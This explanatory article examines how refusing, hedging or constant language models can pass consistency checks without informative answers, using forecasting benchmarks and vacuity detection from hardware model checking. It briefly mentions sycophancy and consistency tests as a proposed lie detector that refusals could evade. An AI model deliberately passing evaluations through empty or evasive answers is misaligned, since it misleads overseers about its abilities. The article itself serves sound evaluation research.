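# Vacuous satisfaction of consistency specifications by refusing, hedging or constant models

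## What does it mean for a model to pass a consistency check without saying anything?

A consistency check tests whether a language model's answers to related questions fit together. A tester might ask a model, "Will the central bank raise interest rates in March?", and then, in a separate conversation, "Will the central bank cut interest rates in March or leave them alone?" Exactly one of these questions has the answer yes, so a model that says yes to both or no to both has contradicted itself. A model that replies "I can't help with predictions" to both questions passes, because the test program only checks for two yeses or two noes.

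The record is accurate, since the model did not contradict itself. But the tester has learned nothing about interest rates, and a model that gave the same reply to every question would get a perfect score. This can happen because a consistency specification sets requirements on how answers to related questions fit together, not on any single answer, so it might not require the model to answer at all.

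### Why anyone tests consistency

A model is often hard to test because nobody knows the correct answers. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) study three such settings in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. A chess engine judges positions better than any human who could check it. Nobody can check a forecast until the date it refers to. And a court that jails a suspect never finds out whether that person would have reoffended if released. Testing the model's beliefs instead is no easier, because there is no settled method for reading beliefs from a model's internals, and asking the model only produces another answer of unknown accuracy.

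Two answers can always be compared with each other, though. Fluri and colleagues compared evaluations from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that plays far above human level. In one position from a master-level game, the engine estimated Black's chance of winning at 68%. After the engine's recommended move, its estimate fell to 0%. A novice can see that at least one of those numbers is badly wrong without knowing which. Failures on this scale were rare. Across 400,000 positions, the engine's evaluation (on a scale from −1 to 1) shifted by more than 0.5 after its recommended move in about 0.03% of cases.

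A failed consistency check proves that at least one answer is wrong, because true answers to a set of questions always fit together. Passing does not prove that the answers are true, since a model can be internally consistent and factually wrong, as Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) point out in their survey, *Consistency in Language Models*. A model can also pass by giving answers that make no claim. Fluri and colleagues knowingly accept this limit, preferring a test that raises no false alarms to one that catches more errors. They also suggest that consistency tests could help detect lying, on the assumption that a model can stay consistent more easily when it tells the truth. Declining to answer makes consistency easier still, so a lie detector built on that assumption would need a rule for handling refusals.

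### The form of a check

Nearly all of these tests have the same shape: if the questions stand in relation R, the answers must stand in relation S. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing that developers should train models for consistency directly, turn this into a score:

φ = 1[R(x₁, …, xₙ) → S(y₁, …, yₙ)] − 1

Here the x's are the questions and the y's are the model's answers. The bracketed term equals 1 when the implication holds and 0 when it fails, so the score is 0 for a consistent group of answers and −1 for an inconsistent one. A model that gives two informative answers that agree therefore gets the same score as a model whose two answers merely don't contradict each other.

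Three checks come up often. The last column of the table gives the versions that *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) applies to models that answer with probabilities. F(P) is the probability the model gives to P.

| Check | R: the questions | S: yes/no answers | S: probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | P and Q mean the same | the answers match | F(P) = F(Q) |
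| Negation | Q is the denial of P | no two yeses, no two noes | F(P) + F(Q) = 1 |
| Entailment | if P is true, Q must be true | no "yes" to P with "no" to Q | F(P) ≤ F(Q) |

A model should give the same answer to "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" and its paraphrase, "Is Australia's capital Canberra?" For negation, Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster that gives a probability of 0.5 to Trump winning a US presidential election and 0.7 to someone else winning, which add up to 1.2 instead of 1. In Fluri and colleagues' entailment example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup has to give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage.

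The exact wording of S matters a good deal once a model can decline to answer. Novikova and colleagues describe negation consistency as requiring a model's predictions to be *opposite* for texts with opposite meanings. Two refusals are not opposites, so they fail this test if it is read strictly. They pass the interest-rate test, which required only that the answers not contradict each other. Both tests could be called negation consistency, and the survey found no commonly agreed definition of consistency, so a reader who sees a high negation score has to look up which rule produced it.

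### Runs and pairs of runs

Computer scientists who verify programs have terms for requirements that compare one output with another. A run, or trace, is the record of one execution of a system, such as one question to a language model together with its reply. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a property of single runs as the set of runs it permits, and a system has the property when all its runs are in that set. "The model never gives out a home address" is such a property, and an inspector could check it by reading the replies one at a time.

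A hyperproperty is a set of *sets* of runs. Each member is an acceptable collection of runs, and a system satisfies the hyperproperty when the set of all its runs is one of those members. One of Clarkson and Schneider's examples is a service agreement under which the mean response time over all executions stays below one second. A single response time, whether slow or fast, isn't enough to determine whether the system meets that agreement.

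A consistency check on two answers is a hyperproperty, meaning that it applies to a set of runs and can't be reduced to a property of single runs. Let *p* be the question whether rates will rise and *not-p* its denial. A model that answers yes to *p* and no to *not-p* is consistent, and so is a model that answers no to *p* and yes to *not-p*. If the check were a property of single runs, it would have to permit all four of these replies, because each belongs to some consistent model. But then it would also pass a model that answers yes to both questions, which contradicts itself.

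Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction in *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models*, using a bank's credit-screening model as an example. An inspector can test "a person with no income should be denied a loan" on individual applicants, but has to run the model twice and compare the results to test that a drop in income never turns a rejection into an approval. The paraphrase check resembles a rule in computer security that runs with the same input must show the same output. Hsu, Sánchez and Bonakdarpour (2020), in *Bounded Model Checking for Hyperproperties*, write that rule as a formula that begins "for every run A and every run B".

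### Vacuous truth and idle systems

In logic, "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is true whenever A is false. For example, "Every defendant this judge released came back for trial" is true if the judge never released anyone. Logicians call such a statement vacuously true. Antecedent failure is the term for an "if… then…" requirement holding only because the "if" part never occurs.

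The antecedent of a consistency check can fail in two ways. First, the questions may not stand in relation R. Christakis and colleagues handle this with a test program that counts inputs that fail the precondition separately from passes and draws new inputs until the precondition holds. Second, the model's answers may make the antecedent false. This is easy to overlook, and one of their own specifications doesn't guard against it. It requires that if a model for reading handwritten digits reads a blurred image correctly, it also reads the sharp original correctly. A model that misreads every blurred image passes every time, because an implication is true whenever its "if" part is false.

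The interest-rate example used the second opening. The two questions were negations of each other, so R held. S required that if the model answers yes to the first question, it must not answer yes to the second, and if it answers no to the first, it must not answer no to the second. The model answered neither yes nor no, so neither "if" condition was met. The specification would still hold of this model if "must not answer yes to the second" were replaced with "must answer that two and two make five". A specification is vacuously satisfied when it holds and would still hold if some part of it were replaced with a stricter demand. Engineers who verify hardware and software designs by machine have methods for finding such passes, known as vacuity detection.

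An older form of the same worry concerns systems that do nothing. In *Proving Liveness Properties of Concurrent Programs*, Owicki and Lamport (1982) divided requirements on programs into safety properties, which state that something bad never happens, and liveness properties, which state that something good eventually does. Their standard example of safety is mutual exclusion, the rule that two processes must never be in their critical sections (code that only one process may run at a time) at once. In his course notes *Liveness*, Lamport observes that an algorithm satisfies this rule trivially if no process ever enters its critical section. Katoen (2019) states the general point in *Safety and Liveness Properties*: "Doing nothing easily fulfils a safety property". Owicki and Lamport called the failures that safety properties do not rule out "sins of omission". The liveness properties they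 offer in response include the requirement that each request for service eventually gets an answer.

"The model never contradicts itself" is a safety requirement of this sort, applied to pairs of runs. Clarkson and Schneider proved that any hyperproperty that forbids bad things in their sense is closed under taking subsets, which means that if a system satisfies it, so does any system with only some of the same runs. If a refusal counts as a missing answer, then refusing more often can never make a consistent model inconsistent, but it can make an inconsistent model consistent if the model drops one answer from each contradictory pair.

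The analogy with liveness is inexact, because a liveness failure shows only in a complete run, which may be infinite, whereas a chatbot's reply ends and anyone can then check whether it contains an answer. Lamport notes that "this happens within a billion years" is a safety property, because a finite record is enough to refute it. By that standard, "the reply commits the model to an answer" is a safety property too. Doing nothing therefore satisfies a safety specification only if the specification doesn't count silence as a failure, and most contradiction tests don't count it as one.

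### Refusing, hedging and constant models

A degenerate satisfier is any model that meets a specification through behaviour that carries no information about the questions. Three simple kinds are worth distinguishing because they pass for different reasons and different checks detect them.

A **refusing model** declines every question, so the test has no answers to compare. If S forbids only clashes between answers, the model passes by antecedent failure.

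A **hedging model** answers every question without committing to anything, either by outputting "perhaps" each time or by giving every event a probability of one half. The probabilities pass the negation check because 0.5 and 0.5 add up to 1. This is not antecedent failure, since the test has answers to compare. Paleka and colleagues concede that a forecaster could pass their negation and paraphrase checks by forecasting 50% for everything. A count of refusals would not flag this model, since it never refuses.

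A **constant model** gives the same substantive answer to every question, such as "yes" or a probability of 90%. It does commit to an answer, and one that always says "yes" is right whenever the correct answer is yes. It passes every paraphrase check but fails the negation check on the first pair, because it answers yes to both questions. In general, a constant answer passes a check when S holds between that answer and itself.

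The boundaries between refusing, hedging and constant models depend partly on how a test reads the replies. If each model always repeats one string, a program that compares only raw text cannot distinguish a model that repeats "I can't help with that" from one that repeats "perhaps" or "yes". But a refusal gives no answer, a hedge such as "perhaps" or a probability of one half favours neither side, and "yes" takes a side regardless of the question. Pres and colleagues warn that consistency training may settle on "degenerate fixed points". They mainly have in mind the cautious kinds, models so conservative that they avoid contradiction trivially. A model that says yes to everything isn't cautious, and it needs a different remedy.

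The refusing, hedging and constant models are idealisations. A working model may refuse medical questions, hedge on elections and say yes to whatever a user seems to want. A single pass rate combines the checks the model passes in these ways with those it passes by giving substantive answers.

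## Which consistency checks do refusing, hedging and constant models pass?

Most models that never change their answer still fail some consistency checks. A model that always says yes, for example, fails the negation check because it says yes to both a statement and its negation. Whether such a model passes a given check depends on its fixed answer and on how the check requires answers to change when the question changes, and can be worked out with a little algebra.

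### Answers that must stay the same and answers that must change

Pres and colleagues describe two main families of checks. In an invariance, a change to the question should leave the answer alone. If f(x) is the model's answer to question x, and g is the change, the requirement is

f(g(x)) = f(x)

The main example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to shift its answers towards what the user seems to believe. A tester asks the same question twice, once with a hint about the user's opinion, and the two answers should match. Paraphrase checks work the same way, and so do bias tests that swap cues about the user's race or gender when these are irrelevant to the question.

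In an equivariance, a change to the question should change the answer in a set way, written g′:

f(g(x)) = g′(f(x))

Negation is the standard case. Here g turns a question into its denial and g′ swaps yes and no.

If a model answers c to every question, the invariance becomes c = c, which always holds. A model that always replies "Tuesday" therefore passes invariance checks for resisting flattery, ignoring demographics and coping with rewording. The equivariance becomes c = g′(c), which holds only when c is a *fixed point* of the required change g′, meaning that g′ leaves c unchanged.

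The negation check requires a model to swap yes and no when a question is negated. A constant model that can only say yes or no always fails, because neither answer stays the same under the swap (it has no fixed point). A constant model can pass if the test allows other answers. If answers are probabilities, p must become 1 − p, so a model that always answers ½ passes. If the model may also say "I decline" or "perhaps", whoever writes the scoring rule must decide what the opposite of "I decline" is. If the rule leaves "I decline" unchanged, a model that always refuses passes.

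Refusals can also fail a consistency check, as they do under a strict reading of negation consistency. Pres and colleagues' definition of factual consistency requires contradictory answers to contradictory statements, so a model that refuses both fails.

Some checks require the answer to change in a way that leaves no substantive answer the same, so every constant model fails these checks. For example, the answers to "In what year did the war end?" and "What was the year after the war ended?" must differ by one. Pres and colleagues give a less artificial case, in which two groups of users have conflicting principles and the answer to each group must follow that group's principles and not the other's, so no single answer works for both.

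### The ten checks of Paleka and colleagues

Paleka and colleagues' forecasting benchmark is a good test case because every answer is a number. Three of its ten checks are negation, paraphrase and entailment (which they call CONSEQUENCE). For the other seven, let P be "it will rain in Boston tomorrow" and Q be "it will rain in New York tomorrow".

AND and OR set limits on the probability of rain in both cities and of rain in at least one. ANDOR requires those two probabilities to have the same sum as the probabilities of rain in Boston and rain in New York. BUT requires the probabilities of "rain in Boston" and "rain in New York but not Boston" to add up to the probability of rain in at least one city. COND is the multiplication rule, which requires the probability of rain in Boston, times the probability of rain in New York if it rains in Boston, to equal the probability of rain in both.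 CONDCOND extends that rule to a third event, R. EXPEVIDENCE requires the probability of rain in Boston to equal the weighted average of its probability if it rains in New York and its probability if it doesn't.

The table puts the same number c in every slot.

| Check | Condition | With c everywhere | Constants that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEGATION | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 | 2c = 1 | ½ |
| PARAPHRASE | F(P) = F(Q) | c = c | all |
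| CONSEQUENCE | F(P) ≤ F(Q) | c ≤ c | all |
| ANDOR | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q) | 2c = 2c | all |
| AND | max(F(P) + F(Q) − 1, 0) ≤ F(P and Q) ≤ min(F(P), F(Q)) | max(2c − 1, 0) ≤ c ≤ c | all |
| OR | max(F(P), F(Q)) ≤ F(P or Q) ≤ min(1, F(P) + F(Q)) | c ≤ c ≤ min(1, 2c) | all |
| BUT | F(P or Q) = F(P) + F(Q but not P) | c = 2c | 0 |
| COND | F(P) × F(Q if P) = F(P and Q) | c² = c | 0 and 1 |
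| CONDCOND | F(P) × F(Q if P) × F(R if P and Q) = F(P and Q and R) | c³ = c | 0 and 1 |
| EXPEVIDENCE | F(P) = F(P if Q) × F(Q) + F(P if not Q) × (1 − F(Q)) | c = c² + c(1 − c) | all |

A forecaster that always answers ½ passes seven of the ten checks and fails BUT, COND and CONDCOND. One that always answers 0 passes nine and fails only NEGATION. One that always answers 1 passes eight and fails NEGATION and BUT. Any other constant passes six. No constant passes all ten, because only ½ passes NEGATION and only 0 passes BUT.

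The forecaster stuck on 0 does so well because its answers nearly describe a possible world, one in which nothing anyone asks about happens. If it rains in neither New York nor Boston, then it doesn't rain in both, in at least one, or in New York but not Boston. The answers become inconsistent only when someone asks about a non-event, such as "Will it stay dry in Boston?" A forecaster stuck on 1 gives inconsistent answers even without such a question, because rain in both cities rules out rain in New York but not Boston.

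Paleka and colleagues name only PARAPHRASE, EXPEVIDENCE and NEGATION as checks that the 50% forecaster would pass. Algebraically, it would also pass CONSEQUENCE, ANDOR, AND and OR.

### How badly constants fail

Counting passes treats small and large violations alike, so Paleka and colleagues also measure the size of each failure. They calculate the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster's probabilities. A forecaster that gives 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its negation loses about 0.01, the smallest loss they count as a failed check.

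Because of the tolerance, any constant between about 0.45 and 0.55 passes NEGATION, and a forecaster that answers 1% to every question passes the other nine checks. Still, no constant passes all ten. At 0.45, the trader's profit on BUT is about 0.14, far above the threshold.

Scoring by the size of violations instead of the number of passes also reverses the ranking. The forecaster stuck on 0 passes the most checks, but its loss on NEGATION is unbounded because it assigns probability 0 to both an event and its negation, one of which must happen. The forecaster stuck on ½ passes fewer checks but has moderate losses: 0.069 on COND, 0.170 on BUT and 0.185 on CONDCOND. Its average loss over the ten checks is about 0.042.

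Paleka and colleagues did not test a forecaster that always answers 0.5, but it would have ranked between two models they did test on questions drawn from news articles. The average violation was 0.06 for o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, and 0.030 for the smaller gpt-4o-mini. The constant forecaster would also do better than o1-mini on their other metric, which measures each violation in standard deviations of an imagined noisy forecaster, with a score of about 0.17 against 0.25. Although no constant forecaster passes every check, a leaderboard that reports only the average could therefore rank one above a real forecaster.

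### Are the checks that constants fail more telling?

If hedging gets a forecaster past some checks but not others, the checks it fails might be better indicators of a forecaster's quality. Paleka and colleagues compared results on each check with accuracy, which they measured by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster that always answers ½ scores 0.25.

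The evaluation used two sets of questions with known outcomes. One came from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and a language model wrote the other from news articles. A high correlation in the table means that forecasters with larger violations on that check, measured by the trader's profit, also tended to be less accurate.

| Check | Does constant ½ pass? | Forecasting sites | News articles |
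|---|---|---|---|
| COND | no | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| CONDCOND | no | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| BUT | no | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| AND | yes | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| NEGATION | yes | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| PARAPHRASE | yes | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| CONSEQUENCE | yes | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| ANDOR | yes | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| EXPEVIDENCE | yes | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| OR | yes | 0.14 | −0.24 |

On the news questions, the three checks that a constant answer of ½ fails have the three highest correlations. On the forecasting-site questions, COND and CONDCOND still have the highest correlations, but BUT's is no higher than ANDOR's, and AND's is high although every constant passes that check. Switching to a metric measured in standard deviations raises BUT's correlation on the forecasting-site questions from 0.20 to 0.67.

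NEGATION may do badly on the news questions because it penalizes hedging forecasters too lightly. Always answering ½ passes the check exactly, and small errors near ½ receive small penalties. If a forecaster gives a question and its negation probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, they miss the required total of 1 by 0.1 and the penalty is 0.01. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 miss by the same amount, but the penalty is nearly six times as large. A forecaster that becomes bolder and more accurate could therefore score worse on this check.

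One training experiment fits that explanation. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning to predict real outcomes, and ran the same ten checks before and after training. Violations fell by 15% overall, by 31% on BUT and by 15% on COND, but rose by 46% on NEGATION. This is only one small model, and the rise may have some other cause.

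Paleka and colleagues did nearly the reverse by making a forecaster more consistent and then measuring its accuracy. Their program prompts gpt-4o-mini for the probability of an event and of its negation, calculates the consistent pair of numbers that the imagined trader would settle on, and gives the first as its forecast. The program can repeat this procedure on its own output, and after four rounds the average violation of NEGATION fell from 0.036 to 0.004. But the average violation rose for COND (0.062 to 0.131), BUT (0.053 to 0.107) and CONDCOND (0.084 to 0.136), and the Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.201.

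As the forecaster improved on NEGATION, it got worse on all three checks that a constant forecast of ½ fails. But it had not simply started answering ½ to every question, because its violations of AND also rose, and no constant forecast violates AND.

However, when the program adjusted its forecasts on EXPEVIDENCE four times in a row, violations fell on all ten checks and the Brier score improved slightly, to 0.173. Every constant model passes EXPEVIDENCE, so a check that cannot catch these models can apparently still help a working one, although Paleka and colleagues do not regard the accuracy gains from this method as reliable.

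The table is weak evidence in any case. Paleka and colleagues tested fifteen set-ups built on eight language models, call their selection "quite limited", and left out any forecaster with a Brier score worse than 0.25. With at most fourteen points, a correlation of −0.36 is hard to tell from zero. Better models also tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which explains some of the high correlations. The sample contained no empty forecaster, so the correlations describe only models that gave substantive forecasts.

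### A forecaster that passes everything and knows nothing

Every constant model fails NEGATION or BUT, but a very simple forecaster passes all ten checks, so even the full set does not catch every empty model. Paleka and colleagues expect that passing many different checks "is difficult without a consistent world model", which may still be true of current language models.

The model lists every combination of yes and no answers to the basic questions and gives each the same probability. Rain in Boston and New York has four combinations, each with probability ¼. That makes rain in Boston ½, rain in both cities ¼, rain in at least one ¾, and rain in New York but not Boston ¼. BUT holds because ½ + ¼ = ¾. The probability of rain in New York given rain in Boston is ½, so COND holds because ½ × ½ = ¼. With a third city, CONDCOND holds because ½ × ½ × ½ = ⅛. The other seven checks hold too.

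This model's answers vary with the "and", "or" and "not" in the question, so it is not a constant model. But its answers would be the same if the questions were about elections or earthquakes. Evidence doesn't change them either, so after a hundred wet days in a row the model still gives rain tomorrow a probability of ½.

Adding more sound consistency checks cannot catch the uniform forecaster, because its forecasts obey the laws of probability. A sound check must accept every set of forecasts that obeys those laws, or it would sometimes flag a correct forecaster.

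Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of stated probabilities fits some probability distribution if and only if no trader can guarantee a profit by betting against them. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using this result to test language models with a single calculation instead of a list of checks. A model that passes cannot fail any further test of coherence on the same answers. But passing shows only that *some* distribution fits those answers. In discussing a stricter test that covers preferences as well as beliefs, Andrews warns that a model's prior and its goals "could be terrible" even if it passes.

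Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, ran the complete test on fifteen newer models. They showed each model sixty days of a stock's returns, divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges, and asked in separate conversations about all fourteen events that can be built from those ranges, such as "the return falls in one of the two middle ranges". The score is the profit a trader can guarantee per unit staked, and it ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2.

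The forecaster that always answers ½ does much worse on this test. It gives ½ to each of four ranges, only one of which can occur, so a trader who sells all four collects twice what they have to pay out. The trader's guaranteed profit is 0.25 per unit staked, more than against any of the fifteen models. When questions have two possible outcomes, ½ is a safe answer, but with four the safe constant is ¼, so no constant is safe for both. By contrast, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most of the models it tested correctly handled mutually exclusive outcomes and nested events.

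The uniform forecaster, which gives ¼ to each range, gets a perfect coherence score of zero. Its Brier score over the fourteen events is 3/14, or about 0.214, whatever the market does. The fifteen real models scored between 0.197 and 0.216. So a forecaster that ignores the data would have come first for coherence and beaten at least one real model on accuracy.

Among the real models, Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 between coherence and accuracy, though some of the models had training data from after the test period and may have memorized the outcomes. The uniform forecaster would be a clear exception to this pattern, and so would a forecaster that was certain of a single invented outcome, which they point out is also perfectly coherent.

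Responding to the prompt can make a model less coherent. When Andrews and Sarkar added a relevant news headline to the prompt, GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts became less coherent. Irrelevant remarks, including one about the user's phone battery being at 70%, had the same effect. Neither kind of addition affects a forecaster that ignores its input.

They also asked for forecasts of returns two, five and ten years ahead. An uninformative forecaster is hardest to spot on such questions, because its forecasts are perfectly coherent and can't be given a Brier score until the outcomes are known.

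### Models that give no number

All of this assumes that the model gives a probability. Paleka and colleagues define a forecaster as a function from questions to numbers between 0 and 1, so a model that declines to answer isn't a forecaster in their sense, and the ten conditions don't apply to it.

Their software enforces the definition. In the basic set-up, it restricts the model's output to a number between 0 and 1. In the version where the model reasons in prose first, gpt-4o-mini extracts a single probability from the prose. If the prose said "I can't predict this" and gpt-4o-mini turned that into 0.5, the refusing model would count in the results as a hedging model and pass seven checks. If gpt-4o-mini returned 0 instead, the refusing model would pass nine.

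Andrews and Sarkar handle refusals differently. Their program accepts only a correctly formatted probability and repeats the request after a refusal, as it does after a network error. Their main model, GPT-OSS-120B, needed repeat requests for only about 1% of its queries, nearly all because of rate limits, provider errors or errors in the response. But a model that refused every time would never produce a forecast to score, so it would neither pass nor fail.

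## How does model checking detect a specification that holds for a trivial reason?

Hardware engineers ran into empty passes long before anyone tested language models for consistency. Verification software could report success on a chip design that met its specification only because nothing in the design ever triggered the specification's condition. Their methods for finding such passes mostly consist of rerunning the same software on a slightly different question.

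### Model checking and the request example

Model checking automatically checks whether a system meets a specification in every possible run. An engineer describes the system as a set of states (for a chip, the possible combinations of signal values) with arrows from each state to the states that can follow it. The specification is a formula in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". The main example uses two of these operators, G and F. G φ means that φ holds at every step from now on, and F φ means that φ holds now or at some later step. If any run breaks the formula, the model checker prints that run as a counterexample.

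*Enhanced Vacuity Detection in Linear Temporal Logic* (Armoni, Fix and colleagues, 2003) points out that most model-checking programs give no explanation when the formula holds. An engineer gets an exact explanation only when the design fails.

The standard example of a misleading pass is the specification "every request is eventually acknowledged":

G(request → F ack)

A specification might require that at every step, if there is a request, an acknowledgment must come then or later. If nothing in the system ever sends a request, the "if" part is false at every step, so the specification holds even if the circuit that sends acknowledgments is broken or missing. This is called antecedent failure, a name that Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, trace to a 1994 paper by Beatty and Bryant. Requests come from the environment of the component being checked,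 meaning whatever the engineer has connected it to. If the engineer's description of that environment never produces a request, every possible component passes.

Engineers could guard against a specification holding trivially by manually writing an extra check that its trigger can occur. Armoni and colleagues believed that this "rather unsystematic approach" was still usual in industry in 2003.

### Parts of a formula that make no difference

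In 1997 Beer, Ben-David, Eisner and Rodeh, at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa, gave a more general definition. A formula passes vacuously if it holds and contains some part, called a subformula, such that the whole still holds when that part is replaced with any other formula. The definition covers antecedent failure as well as cases in which the "if" part makes no difference.

The IBM group reported that about 20% of specifications typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. Later papers on vacuity often repeat the figure, but it is based on one laboratory's experience and describes first runs, when mistakes are most likely.

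Armoni and colleagues, several of whom worked at Intel, published results for seven specifications from processor designs. In one specification, 13 of the 22 parts they tested made no difference to whether it held. But they chose the seven to show how long the method takes, so their results aren't evidence for or against IBM's 20% figure.

### The replacement test

Nobody can apply the definition directly, because that would mean substituting infinitely many formulas. Kupferman and Vardi showed that one substitution is enough for any part of the specification that occurs only once. Armoni and colleagues describe the method, which depends on a property called polarity.

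A part of a formula has positive polarity if it sits under an even number of negations and negative polarity if it sits under an odd number. "If p then q" is shorthand for "not p, or q", so p is negative and q is positive. Polarity determines which replacements make a formula harder to satisfy. For example, a shop's promise of a discount to everyone over 60 is harder to keep than the same promise to everyone over 70, because a looser "if" part creates more obligations. A stricter "then" part also makes the promise harder to keep.

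The test has four steps:

1. Choose a part of the formula and find its polarity.
2. Replace a positive part with "false", which nothing can satisfy, or a negative part with "true", which everything satisfies. Either replacement gives the hardest version of the formula.
3. Run the model checker on this harder formula.
4. If the harder formula holds, the original passed vacuously, because a formula that survives the hardest replacement would survive any other. If it fails, the part mattered, and the model checker prints a counterexample.

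That counterexample violates the harder formula but satisfies the original one, which holds in every run. It is therefore a witness, a run in which the specification holds non-trivially.

In the request example, replacing "F ack" with "false" gives G(request → false), which means that no request is ever sent. If this holds, the original formula passed vacuously. If it fails, the engineer can inspect the counterexample, which contains a request and, because the original formula holds, a later acknowledgment.

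Replacing "request" with "true" gives G(F ack), which means that at every step there is still an acknowledgment to come. This holds in a system that sends an acknowledgment on every clock tick, whether or not one was requested. Such a system meets the original specification, much as a constant model passes a paraphrase check. Checking whether requests ever occur wouldn't reveal the problem, since they may be frequent.

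| System | Every request is acknowledged | No request is ever sent | There is always an acknowledgment to come | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends no requests or acknowledgments | holds | holds | fails | vacuous: "F ack" makes no difference |
| Receives requests, acknowledges on every tick | holds | fails | holds | vacuous: "request" makes no difference |
| Receives requests that may stop, acknowledges each once | holds | fails | fails | not vacuous, with two witnesses |
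| Leaves a request unanswered forever | fails | – | – | ordinary counterexample |

### The cost, and parts that occur twice

Each part needs one more run of the model checker, so the total time is at most that of an ordinary check multiplied by the number of parts. In linear-time logic, where a formula describes one execution of the system at a time, the time for an ordinary check grows in proportion to the size of the system but exponentially with the length of the formula. This is usually manageable because formulas are short and systems are huge.

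In practice, times vary a lot. The main model checker finished testing the harder formulas for six of the seven Intel specifications. One specification took 1,936 seconds to verify and 2,051 seconds to test for vacuity, while another took 611 seconds to verify and 16,132 seconds to test, about 26 times as long. A second program, which looks for counterexamples only in runs of limited length, handled that specification's harder formulas in 25 seconds. Such programs suit the task because the harder formulas are supposed to fail.

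Checking is harder when the same part occurs twice, as in "if the lamp is on now, it is on at the next step". The first "on" is negative and the second is positive, so neither "true" nor "false" is the stricter replacement for both. Replacing both with "true", or both with "false", gives a formula that can't fail. An engineer who tried only these two replacements would conclude that the lamp makes no difference. But the formula fails if the engineer substitutes a statement that is true now and false at the next step.

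Testing the two places separately can give the opposite error, where p seems to matter but doesn't. "At every step, if p then p" is true whatever p is. But replacing only the first p with "true" gives "p at every step", replacing only the second with "false" gives "p at no step", and both can fail.

Armoni and colleagues solved this by replacing every occurrence of the part with a new variable that may be true or false at each step. The model checker then searches every possible pattern of values. This adds only one variable to the description of the system, and the computation required still grows in the same way as for ordinary model checking. They recommend testing the part as a whole and also each occurrence separately, because each test finds vacuous passes that the other misses.

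### Why the definition changed

The new variable also fixed a flaw in the IBM definition. That definition lets an engineer substitute any formula about the system, so the verdict depends on what else the system contains.

Suppose the system is a single lamp that never goes off, and the specification is again that if the lamp is on now, it is on at the next step. Nothing in this system changes, so every formula about it is either always true or always false. No formula that could replace "the lamp is on" is true now and false at the next step, so the pass counts as vacuous. If an unrelated bit that flips between 0 and 1 is added to the system, "if the bit is 1 now, it is 1 at the next step" is false. The same pass then no longer counts as vacuous, although neither the lamp nor the specification has changed. Armoni and colleagues found that adding an operator for "at the previous step" to the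 logic can also change whether a pass counts as vacuous.

They also considered letting the new variable be true in any chosen set of *states*, but rejected this because it finds vacuity too easily and because testing for it is co-NP-complete in the size of the system, which makes it impractical for large designs. They preferred trace vacuity, which lets the variable be true at any chosen set of *points along a run*. Under this definition, the lamp matters with or without the extra bit.

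Gurfinkel and Chechik showed that trace vacuity has a similar problem in branching-time logic, where a formula can compare several possible futures. Their example is a formula meaning "in every state, p is either true in all possible next states or false in all of them". If a system has one state that leads only to itself, there is only one next state, so any replacement for p satisfies the formula and p appears to make no difference. If that state is split into two identical copies and the system can move to either one, a new variable can be true in one copy and false in the other, so p now matters. The result changes even though the two systems behave identically and no ordinary temporal formula can distinguish them.

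Their solution, bisimulation vacuity, counts a part as irrelevant only if replacing it never changes the result, either in the system or in any system with equivalent behaviour. In general, checking this takes a lot of computation. The problem is complete for exponential time for CTL, a standard branching-time logic, and for doubly exponential time for its extension CTL\*. But for formulas that only state what must hold in all possible futures, detecting vacuous passes reduces to ordinary model checking. When each part occurs only once, as in the request example, all these definitions lead to the same verdict.

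### Changing the system instead of the formula

*Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) explains that vacuity detection changes the specification, while its companion, coverage, changes the system instead. To measure coverage, an engineer makes a small change to the system, producing what testers call a mutant, and runs the check again. If the mutant still passes, the specification doesn't constrain whatever changed.

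Suppose an engineer alters a working system so that it sometimes sends acknowledgments nobody requested. Every request still gets an acknowledgment, so the specification still holds, which shows that it doesn't rule out unrequested ones. The replacement test wouldn't have found this gap, because every part of the formula affects whether it holds.

Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so their survival doesn't show that the specification is weak. *DafnyCert* (2026), a tool for programs written in the verification language Dafny, therefore labels a specification weak only when it has evidence that a mutant satisfies the specification and gives a different output from the original program on some permitted input. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which tests whether language models can fix real software issues and prove the fixes correct, requires its specifications to reject at least 80%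 of mutants. Reviewers check each surviving mutant, since a specification may leave some behaviour open on purpose.

Coverage can also find a fault that the replacement test misses. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* describes checks that compare two outputs of the same component. For example, a shop's till might use one routine to calculate the totals on both the screen and the receipt, with a rule that the two must match. Each side of the rule affects whether it holds, so the rule is not vacuous under any definition that *Oracles That Cannot Fail* considers. But an error in the routine changes both totals by the same amount, so the rule still holds. An engineer can expose this gap by breaking the routine on purpose and seeing that the till still passes. A comparison between two answers from one language model has the same weakness.

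### Are some vacuous passes harmless?

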